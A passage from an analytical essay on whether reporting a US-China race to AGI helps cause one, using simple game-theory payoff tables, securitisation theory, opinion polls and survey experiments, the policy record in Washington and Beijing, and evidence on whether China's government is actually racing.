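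The article can then seem to have predicted the race. Officials in Beijing see the new American programme, become nearly certain that the United States is racing, and race as well. Officials in Washington see the Chinese programme and conclude that the journalists were right. Both governments now get 2 when they could have had 4, and neither can improve its position by stopping alone. Biggs describes a similar case, "reactive conflict", in which one side attacks a supposed aggressor, who then fights back. The side that fights back doesn't have to accept the other's opinion of it, and Beijing doesn't have to believe Reed's article if it can see what Washington has done.

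Game theorists call this kind of game a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but may each be tempted to chase a hare. The political scientist Robert Jervis used it to analyse the security dilemma. The authorship charge is strongest in this kind of game, because the governments would have preferred to avoid the race and entered it because their beliefs changed.

### A report that changes nothing

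If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5 and the other payoffs stay the same, racing is worth 5 − 3*p* and restraint is still worth 4 − 4*p*. Racing is then better by 1 + *p*, whatever *p* is. A government might see the payoffs this way if it thought the first country to reach AGI would have a permanent advantage, and wanted that advantage more than mutual restraint.

In this game, which game theorists call the prisoner's dilemma, officials will race whether or not they expect China to, so raising their estimate from 0.25 to 0.40 doesn't change their decision. Both governments get 2 when both would have preferred 4, but Reed's news about China didn't cause that result. The messenger defence therefore works quite well here.

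A writer could still be partly responsible for the value governments place on being first. They may have come to believe in a permanent advantage partly by reading essays about it. If a writer persuades officials that being first is worth more than mutual restraint, he has turned a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, which may matter more than any news about China.

The same is true of writing that dwells on what happens to the loser. If such writing lowers the payoff for restraining alone in the first game from 0 to −2, racing becomes the better choice whenever *p* is above 1/5. Officials who put the chance of a Chinese race at 0.25, and who used to hold back, will now race even though they have learned nothing new about what China is doing.

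### A report that also says racing is dangerous

Readers may learn from the same article that China may be racing and that a race would be dangerous for everyone. Rendall and colleagues describe three dangers: the United States might lose, the race might lead to war, and people might lose control of the AI systems. They argue that a race would leave less time for research on controlling AI and make it harder for the two countries to cooperate on it.

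Suppose a reader who learns this subtracts 1 from both racing payoffs in the first game. Racing alone is now worth 2, and a race between both countries is worth 1. The average payoff from racing becomes 2 − *p*, which is higher than the payoff from restraint only when *p* is above 2/3. When *p* is 0.40, restraint is worth 2.40 and racing 1.60, so the government holds back.

| Game | Racing is better when | Choice at *p* = 0.25 | Choice at *p* = 0.40 |
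|---|---|---|---|
| Original payoffs | *p* is above 1/3 | Restrain (3.00 against 2.75) | Race (2.60 against 2.40) |
| Racing alone is worth 5 | Always | Race (4.25 against 3.00) | Race (3.80 against 2.40) |
| Both racing payoffs are 1 lower | *p* is above 2/3 | Restrain (3.00 against 1.75) | Restrain (2.40 against 1.60) |

This may be too favorable to warnings. If people lost control of an AI system far more capable than they are, the country that had held back would suffer too, so perhaps the reader should also subtract 1 from the payoff for restraining alone. Racing would then be better when *p* was above 1/2. At 0.40, restraint would still be better, but only by 2.00 to 1.60.

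Some readers may also fear defeat more than an accident, and a warning about accidents will not hold them back. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Alexandr Wang and Eric Schmidt, who say that a race could lead officials to "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" if falling behind seemed unacceptable. Schmidt chaired the commission that told Americans in 2021 that they had to win.

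Whether the authorship charge holds therefore depends on which game the governments think they are playing and on what else they learn from the text. A bare report that China may be racing can lead two cautious governments to race, but it makes no difference to governments that were going to race anyway. If the report comes with a persuasive account of the dangers, it may do no harm even when the governments are cautious. We can't tell which of these has happened just from the word "race" in an article.

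Unlike the players in this game, real governments consist of many people who disagree, can race a little or a lot, and can watch each other and change course. A single article is very unlikely to raise anyone's estimate from 0.25 to 0.40, though years of similar articles might.

### Emergency measures at home

Talk of a race could also speed up American AI development by making the public willing to accept things it would otherwise refuse, even if American officials' expectations of Beijing didn't change. The theory of "securitisation", which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), describes how a political problem comes to count as a matter of security.

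The three treat calling something a security issue as an action in itself, like placing a bet or naming a ship. According to an introduction on the website E-International Relations, a speaker first has to present something as a threat to the survival of something else, such as a nation, and the audience then has to accept this. Only then can leaders break the normal rules to deal with the threat. E-International Relations' *Security as a Normative Issue* notes that the audience may instead deny that there is a threat, or object to the proposed response.

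Werner reads the AI companies' statements about China in this way. She thinks presenting AI as a struggle with China is now essentially the only effective way to get both American parties to support public spending on it. If she is right, the claim that there is a race could become true through domestic politics. Congress might fund a crash programme because voters had accepted that the nation's survival was at stake, and the United States would then be racing, whatever China had been doing before.

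Not every policy that officials justify by mentioning China fits the theory. A secret programme modelled on the Manhattan Project probably would. The Trump administration's promise to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers", which Rendall and colleagues quote, is harder to classify. Repealing regulations through the usual procedures is ordinary politics, even if the stated reason is a foreign rival. It would be securitisation if the sense of emergency allowed officials to skip steps they would otherwise have to take.

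Reed isn't asking for emergency measures, so she is not the speaker in this theory. But her article may affect whether the audience accepts what a president says. A senator who distrusts both the president and companies that want contracts may trust a reporter who has spent months on the documents and has nothing to sell. Her independence could make her more useful to advocates of a crash programme than Pryor is. But a careful article might give the senator grounds to refuse the measures, for example by showing that the Chinese programme is smaller than the president claims.

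### Options that nobody considers

In the game, the officials always compare racing with restraint, but real officials may not. If they picture two runners on a track, they naturally ask how to run faster and don't consider an agreement to stop. They then treat it as certain that China will race, without ever having argued that it will. With *p* equal to 1, racing is worth 2 and restraint 0, so restraint looks foolish.

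An option can become unavailable because nobody considered it. Suppose a government doesn't expect to negotiate over AI and therefore pays no engineers to work out how one country could check another's data centres. Five years later a minister proposes a limit on large computing clusters, and her advisers tell her that it can't be verified, which is true only because nobody worked out how. Rendall and colleagues add that racing is likely to promote secrecy, which would make it harder for the public to debate the risks.

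Biggs noticed that some theories move people to action by presenting a goal as a fact about the world. His examples are the arguments that markets are natural, so we should create them, and that revolution is inevitable, so we should start one. These arguments make little logical sense, because nobody needs to bring about something that will happen anyway. The argument that an AI race is inevitable, so we must run it, has the same flaw, though it may appeal to people for the same reason.

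Governments that see each other as rivals can still consider cooperating. American and Soviet leaders had no doubt that they were in an arms race, which gave them a reason to negotiate, and in 1972 they agreed to limit some of their nuclear missiles. Cooperation might also be missing from discussions of AI because officials have considered it and think the other side would cheat, not because journalists described a race.

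Merton thought that people could break out of a self-fulfilling prophecy only by giving up the belief that started it. But he wrote that people do not drop false ideas just because they are told the truth, any more than a paranoiac gives up his delusions when told they are groundless. He was writing about racial prejudice, which may be harder to shift than an official's estimate of a foreign AI programme. Still, if he was even partly right, articles denying that there is a race may not undo the effect of articles announcing one.

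### Forecasts that defeat themselves

Merton mentioned in a footnote that a prophecy can also destroy itself. He called this a "suicidal prophecy", though "self-defeating prophecy" is now more common. Suppose an epidemiologist announces that an epidemic will grow because each infected person is infecting more than one other. Ortmann points out that people who hear such a statement may change their behaviour, and governments may impose restrictions. If they do enough, the epidemic shrinks and the forecast turns out to be wrong, though it may have saved many lives.

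Someone who forecasts a race to AGI may hope that the forecast helps prevent it. Suppose a journalist wrote that two countries would be racing by 2028, and this worried both governments so much that they agreed on limits. His forecast would have been wrong, but it would have done good. Critics might later call him an alarmist, unfairly, because no race took place.

One article can contain both self-fulfilling and self-defeating prophecies. Suppose American officials read that China will probably reach AGI first. They double their spending, China responds, and the United States gets there first. The forecast of a Chinese victory was self-defeating, but any claim in the article that the countries were racing has become truer. It is therefore better to ask what effect each claim had than whether the whole article was self-fulfilling.

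Fear makes people safer in an epidemic more reliably than it does in a race. Someone afraid of infection stays at home, which protects her and her neighbours. But in the first version of the game, a government afraid of its rival protects itself by racing, which makes the rival more afraid. A journalist who wants his forecast of a race to fail therefore can't rely on frightening people about China. His readers must also come to believe that racing is worse than they thought, or that the other side would agree to hold back.

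### Do governments learn about each other from essays?

The messenger's defender will again object that governments rely on their intelligence services and not on the press. Research on real bank runs gives this objection some support. Biggs reviews statistical studies of American banks from before federal deposit insurance. In the panic of 1893, banks that suspended withdrawals and later reopened looked much like banks that had no trouble, so runs evidently hit sound banks. But there is little evidence that runs often destroyed them. Studies of the 1930s, including the Chicago panic of 1932 on which Merton based his story, found that the banks that failed already differed in important ways from those that survived. Sound banks could survive because large depositors knew more about the banks' finances and kept their money there. Governments might be like the large depositors and ignore rumours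 that worry everyone else.

Biggs also describes an experiment in which visitors to a music website could see how often other people had downloaded each song. The researchers secretly reversed the rankings, so that the most popular song appeared to be the least popular. The false rankings made some of the worst songs more popular, but the very best songs gradually climbed back up the list.

However, governments know less about each other's AI than a large depositor knew about a bank. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that measurements of what it can do are often wrong. A satellite can photograph a data centre but can't show what the software inside will be able to do next year. In the game, *p* also concerns a choice that the rival may not have made yet, in which case spies can't discover it.

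A government may also react to an article that it knows is wrong. Suppose an American article describes a Chinese crash programme that Chinese analysts know doesn't exist. If senators keep quoting the article, the analysts learn that the United States may be about to race. Similarly, a depositor might withdraw her money from a bank that she knows is sound, because she expects less informed depositors to withdraw theirs and ruin it.

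The objection is also weaker in domestic politics. Voters don't see classified intelligence, and most of what they know about Chinese AI comes from the press. If Congress won't pay for a crash programme until voters accept that there is an emergency, then what voters read matters, even if intelligence officers learn nothing from it.

The defender has a stronger case when defending Reed herself. One article probably changes very little in either capital compared with a presidential speech or a new export control. In the first version of the game, an article that raised officials' estimate of the probability that China is racing by one percentage point would change their decision only if the estimate was already very close to 1/3. Reed, like anyone else outside the government, would find it hard to know whether it was.

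## Evidence that talk of a race changes opinion and policy

An article like Reed's could make a government more afraid of its rival or make voters accept emergency measures, but that doesn't show that any article has done so. The evidence comes from experiments and polls about what ordinary people think, and from the record of what officials in Washington and Beijing have said and done. Experiments are the best of these for identifying causes. If researchers choose at random which participants read an article, and those participants then answer questions differently from the rest, the article is probably the reason.

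### An experiment from 2018

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describe the experiment that comes closest to testing whether talk of a race changes opinion. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 2,000 American adults for them in June 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT. All respondents first read that, according to leading analysts, an "AI arms race" was beginning, in which the United States and China were spending billions on AI for purposes including surveillance, autonomous weapons and propaganda.

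The researchers then divided people at random into four groups. The control group read nothing more, and each of the others read one short article:

- The nationalist article said that some military and industry leaders wanted the government to spend much more on AI to stay ahead of China. It quoted a leaked memo in which a National Security Council official compared China's effort to the Manhattan Project.
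- The article on dangers said that the two countries might rush to use military systems they couldn't control, with catastrophic accidents as a result. It quoted Elon Musk, who thought such competition the likeliest cause of a third world war.
- The "common humanity" article had the same paragraph about accidents but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking instead. He warned that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation, and added that researchers could also use it for the good of the world.

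All participants then rated their agreement with two statements on a scale from 2 ("strongly agree") to −2 ("strongly disagree"). One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race, even if it had to give up some advantages.

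| Group | People | More military AI: agree | More military AI: disagree | More military AI: average | Cooperate: agree | Cooperate: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 510 | 49% | 14% | 0.62 | 49% | 0.55 |
| Nationalist | 505 | 48% | 17% | 0.54 | 46% | 0.44 |
| Dangers | 493 | 46% | 20% | 0.43 | 50% | 0.61 |
| Common humanity | 492 | 50% | 13% | 0.61 | 51% | 0.60 |

The averages are based on the weighted percentages in the survey's appendix and exclude people who answered "I don't know", who made up 12% to 16% of each group.

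Zhang and Dafoe concluded that the articles did little to change people's preferences, with one exception. They report that the article on dangers reduced agreement with more military AI by 27%. That figure makes the change sound bigger than it was, because the share of people who agreed was only three percentage points lower than in the control group, though the share who disagreed was six points higher. The 27% is probably a relative fall in an average score. By the calculation in the table, the average was 0.43 instead of 0.62, which is about 30% lower. But this kind of percentage depends on where zero is on the scale. If the answers had been scored from 1 to 5, the averages would have been 3.43 and 3.62, and the same difference would have been about 5%.

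It is also odd that the common humanity article had no such effect, since it described the same accidents in the same words. Perhaps Musk's mention of a third world war frightened people more than Hawking's warning did, or perhaps Hawking's hopeful ending reassured them. Some of the difference may be luck. Each of the three articles was compared with the control group on two statements, which makes six comparisons. Even if none of the articles had any effect, there would be roughly a one-in-four chance that at least one comparison would pass the usual test for a real effect.

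The nationalist article matters more for judging Pryor, and it didn't increase support for military AI. Its readers supported military AI slightly less than the control group did, though with about 500 people in each group, a difference that small could easily be chance.

A good part of the American public apparently wanted both to build military AI and to negotiate, although a government in the game of racing and restraint has to pick one. Across the whole sample, opinions of military AI and of cooperation were almost unrelated (the correlation was −0.05, where −1 would mean that support for one always went with opposition to the other). The link was a little stronger among people who had read about the dangers, at −0.12, according to the Center for the Governance of AI's *Additional data analysis results*. Zhang and Dafoe suggest that future research should test messages explaining that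 more military AI makes cooperation less likely.

### Everyone had already read about the race

The control group had also read that an arms race was beginning, so its members were more like Reed's readers than like people who had never heard of a race. The readers of the nationalist article were more like Pryor's. Comparing the two groups shows the effect of adding urging to a description, but not the effect of the description itself, because everyone in the experiment read one.

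The nationalist article may have changed so little for either of two reasons, which have opposite implications for Reed. The opening sentence about an arms race may already have persuaded everyone who was open to persuasion, so that the urging could add nothing. Or neither the description nor the urging may have affected anyone. The table would look the same in both cases, so the experiment can't be used to defend Reed. It does support a modest defence of Pryor, which is that his last sentence may not have made his article much more harmful than Reed's.

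The comparison doesn't isolate even the effect of urging. The leaked memo in the nationalist article made a new factual claim, that China was on a path to "getting there first", so its readers got more description as well as more urging. The two statements also mentioned China and an arms race, so a control group that had skipped the opening sentence would still have encountered the idea when it reached the questions.

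The study is also old. Its arms-race questions were about military AI and not AGI, and each respondent read only a few sentences, once.

### Later studies of weapons and crises

The result that looks worst for Reed comes from a Gallup survey of 3,128 American adults in the spring of 2025. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports that 39% supported developing AI-enabled weapons and 48% opposed it. When respondents were asked to suppose that another country was working on such weapons, support rose to 53%. This single factual supposition, which didn't urge respondents to do anything, accompanied a 14-point rise in support, whereas a whole article of nationalist argument had produced no rise in 2018.

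This is still weaker evidence than an experiment. Axios describes no random assignment, and Gallup seems to have put both questions to the same people. Someone who has just opposed AI weapons may well feel that she ought to reconsider when asked "but what if another country were building them?" She also has to assume that another country is building them, while a reader of Reed's article can doubt it. But the poll result is what the authorship charge predicts, and the charge's supporters can fairly cite it.

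A later experiment gives some reason for caution about how much the rival matters. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes a study that Ondřej Rosendorf and three colleagues ran in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. They varied what people read about the risk that an autonomous weapon would hit the wrong target, and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Information about the risk affected support in similar ways in all four countries, while the identity of the enemy made no significant difference. That agrees with the 2018 result for the article on dangers, but the experiment was about using weapons against an enemy, not competing to build them first.

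*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* reports a small test of whether frightening scenarios make people more hopeful about cooperation. The participants were 42 people from a Telegram channel connected with the online forum LessWrong. About half of them first imagined being an American president whose advisers recommend a military strike because China is about to hand control of its forces to a rapidly improving AI. Of those who read this scenario, 38% authorised the strike. They then put the chance that the two countries would ever allow inspections of each other's AI laboratories at 28%, against 23% in the other half. This proves very little, because the sample was small and came from one unusual community. The scenario also described a crisis that called for a decision, which is quite different from a report that two countries are racing.

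### What voters want

Polls show that many Americans care about leading in AI. In spring 2025, 37% of the 2,000 people surveyed for RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) rated the importance of American leadership 10 out of 10, and 72% rated it at least 6. Their ratings of how much a Chinese lead would concern them were almost identical. A year later, 43% of the 3,488 adults in Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) called it extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI, and 22% called it not too important or not important at all. The two polls used different scales, so they can't show whether opinion changed.

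A poll that asks everyone the same question at one time can't show that years of race talk have changed opinion, because there is no comparison group of otherwise similar Americans who never heard of a race. People might value American leadership because of what they have read about China and AI, but they might also have disliked the Chinese government for decades or want their country to lead in everything. Politicians may even have begun talking about a race because their polls showed that voters already felt this way.

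The differences between groups also don't show whether talk of a race changes opinion. Pew Research Center found that 54% of Republicans and Republican leaners thought American leadership extremely or very important, compared with 34% of Democrats and Democratic leaners. Trump's talk of a race may have persuaded Republicans, or he may be saying what they already thought. Among people over 65, 56% gave these answers, compared with 26% of those under 30, but these age groups differ in many ways besides the news they follow.

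One of RAND's results counts slightly against the idea that race talk creates fear of China. People who knew more about AI applications thought American leadership more important, but they were no more worried than others about a Chinese lead. If talk of a race caused the worry, these people would presumably have heard more of it and been more worried. RAND suggests that the worry reflects a broader view of China as a competitor. However, people who know more about AI applications may not have heard more talk of a race, since someone can use ChatGPT every day without reading about geopolitics.

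Among Pew's respondents, 36% also thought China was more advanced in AI than the United States, 12% thought the reverse, and a third weren't sure. Zhang and Dafoe had found a milder version of the same belief in 2018 and suggested that media reports of China catching up might be responsible. They wanted researchers to test the effect of accurate, unexaggerated information on opinion.

Another poll shows that voters can accept a forecast about China without accepting the advice that politicians attach to it. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes a Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters in April 2026. Respondents chose between stricter rules for AI, even if the United States might lose its lead over China as a result, and weaker rules. A majority chose the stricter rules. In a survey by the same firm a year earlier, a majority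 had also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China down, so these voters weren't indifferent to China. Speaker Johnson's argument against a moratorium depended on his audience believing that losing the lead would be worse than going without the rules, and most of these voters evidently didn't believe that.

This counts more against the view that race talk works mainly by making the public demand a race than against the view that it works by influencing a few hundred officials.

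### American officials and the word "China"

The public record shows that officials have used race language to justify policies, but not that they would have acted differently without it.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects many examples of race language and its use. When Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing called "Winning the AI Race", he said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", and contrasted this with European-style regulation. Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI on the grounds that its safeguards threatened American leadership. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the argument behind such decisions, that a country must give up safety oversight to win.

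*When the Chips Are Down* (April 2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim, focuses on how the technology industry has used the story of a race. Transformer's article, which draws on that research, reports that OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on Trump's AI Action Plan and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. The article also discloses that Transformer's main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, supported two of the research organisations that the article credits with shaping the Biden administration's thinking about China.

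AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* similarly holds that people with industry motives have used arms-race talk the most since the mid-2010s, chiefly to resist regulation. But a company that dislikes a safety law would oppose it anyway, and a senator who already agreed with the company may have gained only better arguments for that position.

Some evidence suggests that talk of a race influenced decisions. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy at the think tank New America, told Transformer it is an "open secret" in Washington that people can get anything done if they attach the word "China" to it. Transformer also quotes reporters who spoke privately to Biden's senior officials and heard in every conversation that the aim was to keep China from getting there first. Officials have less reason to perform in private than in a speech, though they were still talking to reporters.

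The chip controls of October 2022 look like the clearest case of talk of a race changing policy, though fear of China's military may have been enough to produce them. Schmidt and Work's commission had asked for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment in 2021, and Jason Matheny, who had worked for the commission, was one of the people behind the 2022 controls. Transformer says that the wish to keep China from reaching AGI first was part of the motive. But it also says that the ideas that made AGI seem urgent became popular among officials after the release of ChatGPT, a month after the controls.

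On the other side, two administrations have used the same language of a race to defend nearly opposite policies, so that language can't by itself explain either policy. Biden's officials wanted to win by keeping advanced chips from China. Under Trump, the White House adviser David Sacks said that winning meant having the world run on American technology, and he thought it better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to make its own. The government later allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China with conditions, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that the United States has not been racing consistently.

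The argument also fails quite often. In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws but didn't enact it, even though supporters warned that America would lose to China without it. This counts against Abiri's claim that linking AI leadership to national security makes the case against regulation almost impossible to resist. According to Transformer, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up, but one official decided this was a sales pitch.

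These failures show that race talk isn't enough to secure a policy. It could still make some policies more likely, just as advertising can sell more cars even though most people who see an ad don't buy a car. To find out, researchers would have to compare similar bills that differ in whether their supporters mentioned China, or read what officials wrote to each other before they decided. Abiri instead takes the argument for deregulation on its own terms and asks whether deregulation would make a country safer.

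### How the talk reaches Beijing

It is more difficult to find out whether American talk has made China race harder. Abiri notes that the Chinese government deliberates in secret, so scholars have to infer its intentions from public statements and changes in its rules.

Those statements include plenty of competitive language. President Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's leaders in October 2018 that China should occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies, and in April 2025 he urged officials to master high-end chips and basic software. In the *People's Daily*, the computer scientist Gao Wen described AI as a commanding height in the competition among major powers. Abiri concludes that Party leaders present AI as a zero-sum contest for national survival, which seems stronger than these quotations justify. None of them mentions AGI or a lasting advantage for whoever builds it first.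 They are therefore consistent with Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim, which Rendall and colleagues quote, that the story of a race to superintelligence and permanent dominance comes almost entirely from people associated with the United States.

The order of events also makes it hard to blame American writers for China's ambitions. Transformer dates American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when Beijing published its AI plan. If that is right, the Chinese plan set off the American talk, which may have made things worse afterwards but didn't create those ambitions.

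Since then, American export controls have given China a separate reason to compete. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how the controls made AI development in China more expensive and uncertain. In a 2023 speech to the Security Council about AI, China's ambassador to the United Nations accused an unnamed developed country of obstructing other countries' technology and forming "exclusive small clubs". He objected more to what the United States did than to how Americans described it.

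Samm Sacks was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House released its Action Plan. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at one meeting pointed to the Plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, and said it made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. Critics expect race talk to do harm in this way, by weakening the people on the other side who want restraint. But this is one person's remark, reported secondhand, and it concerns a government's statement about its own plans, not a journalist's report.

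Chinese commentators can also treat an American warning as a tactic in the race. In September 2026, after Amodei had called for a slowdown in an essay and Johnson had ruled out a moratorium, Global Times quoted several Chinese experts who thought the two men wanted the same thing. Ma Jihua, a telecom analyst, said that companies with a shrinking lead naturally want everyone else to slow down, and predicted that none of those companies would slow down itself. Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the warnings about runaway AI a "packaged narrative" that protected investors. Their suspicion had some basis, because Amodei's essay also called for tighter controls on chip exports to China.

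Global Times is a state newspaper, so its experts may only show what Beijing wants people to hear. Still, their reaction matters for the claim that a warning can make a report of a race harmless. In the game, a warning helped because it made racing look worse to the government that believed it. If Chinese officials agree with Ma, the same warning may persuade Americans and leave Beijing more suspicious.

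In their review of the literature on an "AI cold war", He and Heeks list self-reinforcing militarisation among the effects that critics attribute to the narrative. Rendall and colleagues are more cautious, predicting only that China may feel compelled to race if the story of a race takes hold.

### How to measure the effect of description alone

A better experiment would begin with people who read nothing about a race. Researchers could assign readers at random to four articles of the same length:

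1. An article about American AI that doesn't mention China or any rival.
2. Reed's article, which reports that the two governments are racing to AGI.
3. Pryor's article, which is the same except that it ends with "America must win."
4. Reed's article with an added account of the dangers of racing.

The difference between the first two groups' answers would be the effect of the description. The difference between Reed's readers and Pryor's would be the effect of the recommendation, and the last group's answers would show whether a warning cancels any harm. The questions would have to avoid the word "race" and the phrase "fall behind", which would describe a race to the group that hadn't read about one. They should cover how likely China is to pursue AGI as fast as it can, as well as whether the United States should speed up or seek an agreement, so that researchers could tell whether people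 changed their minds because they feared China more. Asking again a month later would show whether the change lasted.

The experiment would need far more people than the one in 2018. With 500 in each group, researchers could reliably detect only changes in agreement of about nine percentage points or more. To detect a change of three points, they would need roughly 4,400 in each group, or more than 17,000 in all. One article probably has a small effect, so a smaller study that found nothing would not clear Reed.

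Ordinary readers also don't set policy. A version with congressional staff would be more informative, but recruiting thousands of them would be hard. A Chinese version is also possible, since Rosendorf and his colleagues surveyed members of the public in China, but the officials who decide on AI budgets in Beijing are very unlikely to take part.

The 2018 respondents would have suited this experiment better than today's, because far fewer of them had formed an opinion about an AI race. Readers in 2026 have heard from two presidents and most of the large AI companies that there is a race. If Reed's article made no difference to these readers, it might be because descriptions of a race are harmless, or because the readers had absorbed the description years before she wrote it.

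## Whether accuracy is a defence

If a critic showed Reed that her article had helped an official in Beijing get a larger budget, she would probably reply that the article was accurate. That reply depends on three premises:

- The evidence supported her claim when she published it.
- Her readers were entitled to know it.
- Telling people what they are entitled to know is not wrong, even if others act badly on it.

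If all three are true, Reed did nothing wrong by publishing. The defence depends on her evidence because a report can be right by luck or wrong despite the reporter's care.

Voters are entitled to the best available account of a rival government's plans, including how uncertain that account is. A reporter with poor evidence can't excuse a claim by saying that the public had a right to hear it.

### Four claims in one

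The statement that the United States and China are racing to AGI can mean any of four things, or all of them together:

1. American companies are racing each other to AGI.
2. The American government means to win.
3. Some Chinese companies are pursuing AGI.
4. The Chinese government is racing to superintelligence.

The claim about American companies has the best support, and critics of race talk insist on it. In 2025 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher on Chinese AI, wrote in The Wire China that the leading companies were together investing hundreds of billions of dollars in reaching AGI, and described the race as "being run between U.S. companies". The executives who called for an industry-wide slowdown in September 2026 more or less confirmed this, since a company with no rivals to fear could have slowed down alone.

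The American government plainly wants to lead in AI. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes Vice President JD Vance's warning that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." It also quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's statement that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI systems whose goals don't quite match the goals people want them to have. It is less clear that the government wants to win a race to AGI. According to Transformer, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea that AGI is imminent "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". A reporter can safely write that Washington wants to lead in AI, but if she writes that it is racing to AGI, she should explain why some of the people in charge don't believe AGI is close.

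Some Chinese companies do want AGI. The heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu AI have said so, and Alibaba's chief executive has called it his company's primary objective. But they have much less money to spend on it than American companies. Transformer reports that Zhipu had raised a total of about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Several prominent Chinese scientists also doubt that larger language models will be enough to reach AGI, and think it will need a body that can act in the physical world. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Transformer that Chinese developers were racing in other ways, such as making AI cheaper to run and getting people to use it. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* expresses the same idea in its title.

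Most of the factual dispute is about whether the Chinese government is trying to get there first. Reed's headline also depends on this claim, because two governments can't be racing if only one is trying to win.

### Is the Chinese government racing?

Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) is the best-known argument that the description of an AI race is inaccurate. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes its central point: "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win." Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks that the story of a race between the United States and China for global dominance began as a fiction and largely remains one. He takes superintelligence seriously and finds it plausible that AI could one day allow whoever is ahead to stay ahead indefinitely. But he objects that people in the West have attributed the ambition to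 gain such a lead to China without good evidence.

He and Loke give several reasons in The Wire China. Most of Beijing's influential policy advisers didn't expect AGI soon, China's leaders hadn't made it a national priority, and there was no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. Transformer adds that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive plan for AI, never mentions AGI or superintelligence. The March 2026 five-year plan mentions general AI, but only to say that China will "explore development paths" for it. The government also hasn't tried to bring the country's computing power under central control, a step Transformer considers necessary for a serious state programme.

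Rendall and colleagues reached a similar but more guarded conclusion in October 2026, writing that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They see less secrecy and fewer controls on technology than in the nuclear arms race, and they say that China is not obviously acting, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States.

The best case on the other side comes from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Eric Schmidt and the retired general Jack Shanahan had written op-eds criticising the United States for concentrating on AGI and praising China for putting AI to use. CSET agreed with their criticism of the United States but replied that China has "by no means de-emphasized its state-sponsored pursuit of AGI". In its account, China is spreading AI through the economy while also pursuing AGI, and is backing large language models, AI modelled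 on the brain, brain-computer interfaces, and "embodied" AI that learns by acting in the world.

If CSET is right, two of the critics' arguments are weaker than they look. A plan to put AI into factories and cities isn't evidence against an AGI programme if Chinese scientists expect AGI to come from machines that learn there. And the lack of centralised computing power is little evidence against a programme that doesn't rely mainly on computing power.

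People who think China is racing can add that governments hide their most important weapons programmes, as the United States hid the Manhattan Project. China may also be spending less because export controls keep it from buying chips, not because it wants AGI less. Amadori and colleagues mention other signs of official interest, including a government announcement of 1 trillion yuan for AI and robotics and reports that Chinese AI leaders had been warned not to travel to the United States.

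This is good evidence that the Chinese state supports research aimed at AGI, but much weaker evidence that it is racing to superintelligence. A government may fund several long-term approaches because it doesn't know which will work, and none of this shows that Beijing thinks it must be first. Secrecy could explain why we haven't seen better evidence, but it can't replace that evidence, since the same argument could be used to claim that France has a secret programme.

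The claim that the Chinese government is racing therefore remained unproven in late 2026. But the statement in The Wire China that "China is not presently racing towards AGI" is also a little too confident. Rendall and colleagues' wording, "does not yet appear", fits the evidence better.

Arbel and Tokson, two law professors, object for a different reason. They argue that AI has no finish line and that a leader can't keep its lead for long, because others copy its methods. OpenAI released its first "reasoning" model in September 2024, and DeepSeek followed with a rival four months later. They admit that leads have lasted decades in stealth aircraft and advanced chipmaking equipment, but think AI spreads more easily. They also doubt that an intelligence explosion would make a lead permanent, because returns usually diminish.

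If they are right, the race isn't worth winning, but it could still be happening. If two prospectors race to a mine that has no gold in it, a reporter can describe their race accurately, but she would be wrong to write that the winner will be rich.

### The dialogue on "super intelligence"

In May 2026 Trump and Xi met in Beijing and agreed to start talks between their governments about AI, which the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. They met again in Washington in late September and agreed on a channel for dealing with AI incidents, with the next round of talks to follow in November.

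In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said the channel would first require each government to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree, he said, on which incidents were serious enough to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the summit's limited results might already be close to the most the US-China relationship could bear.

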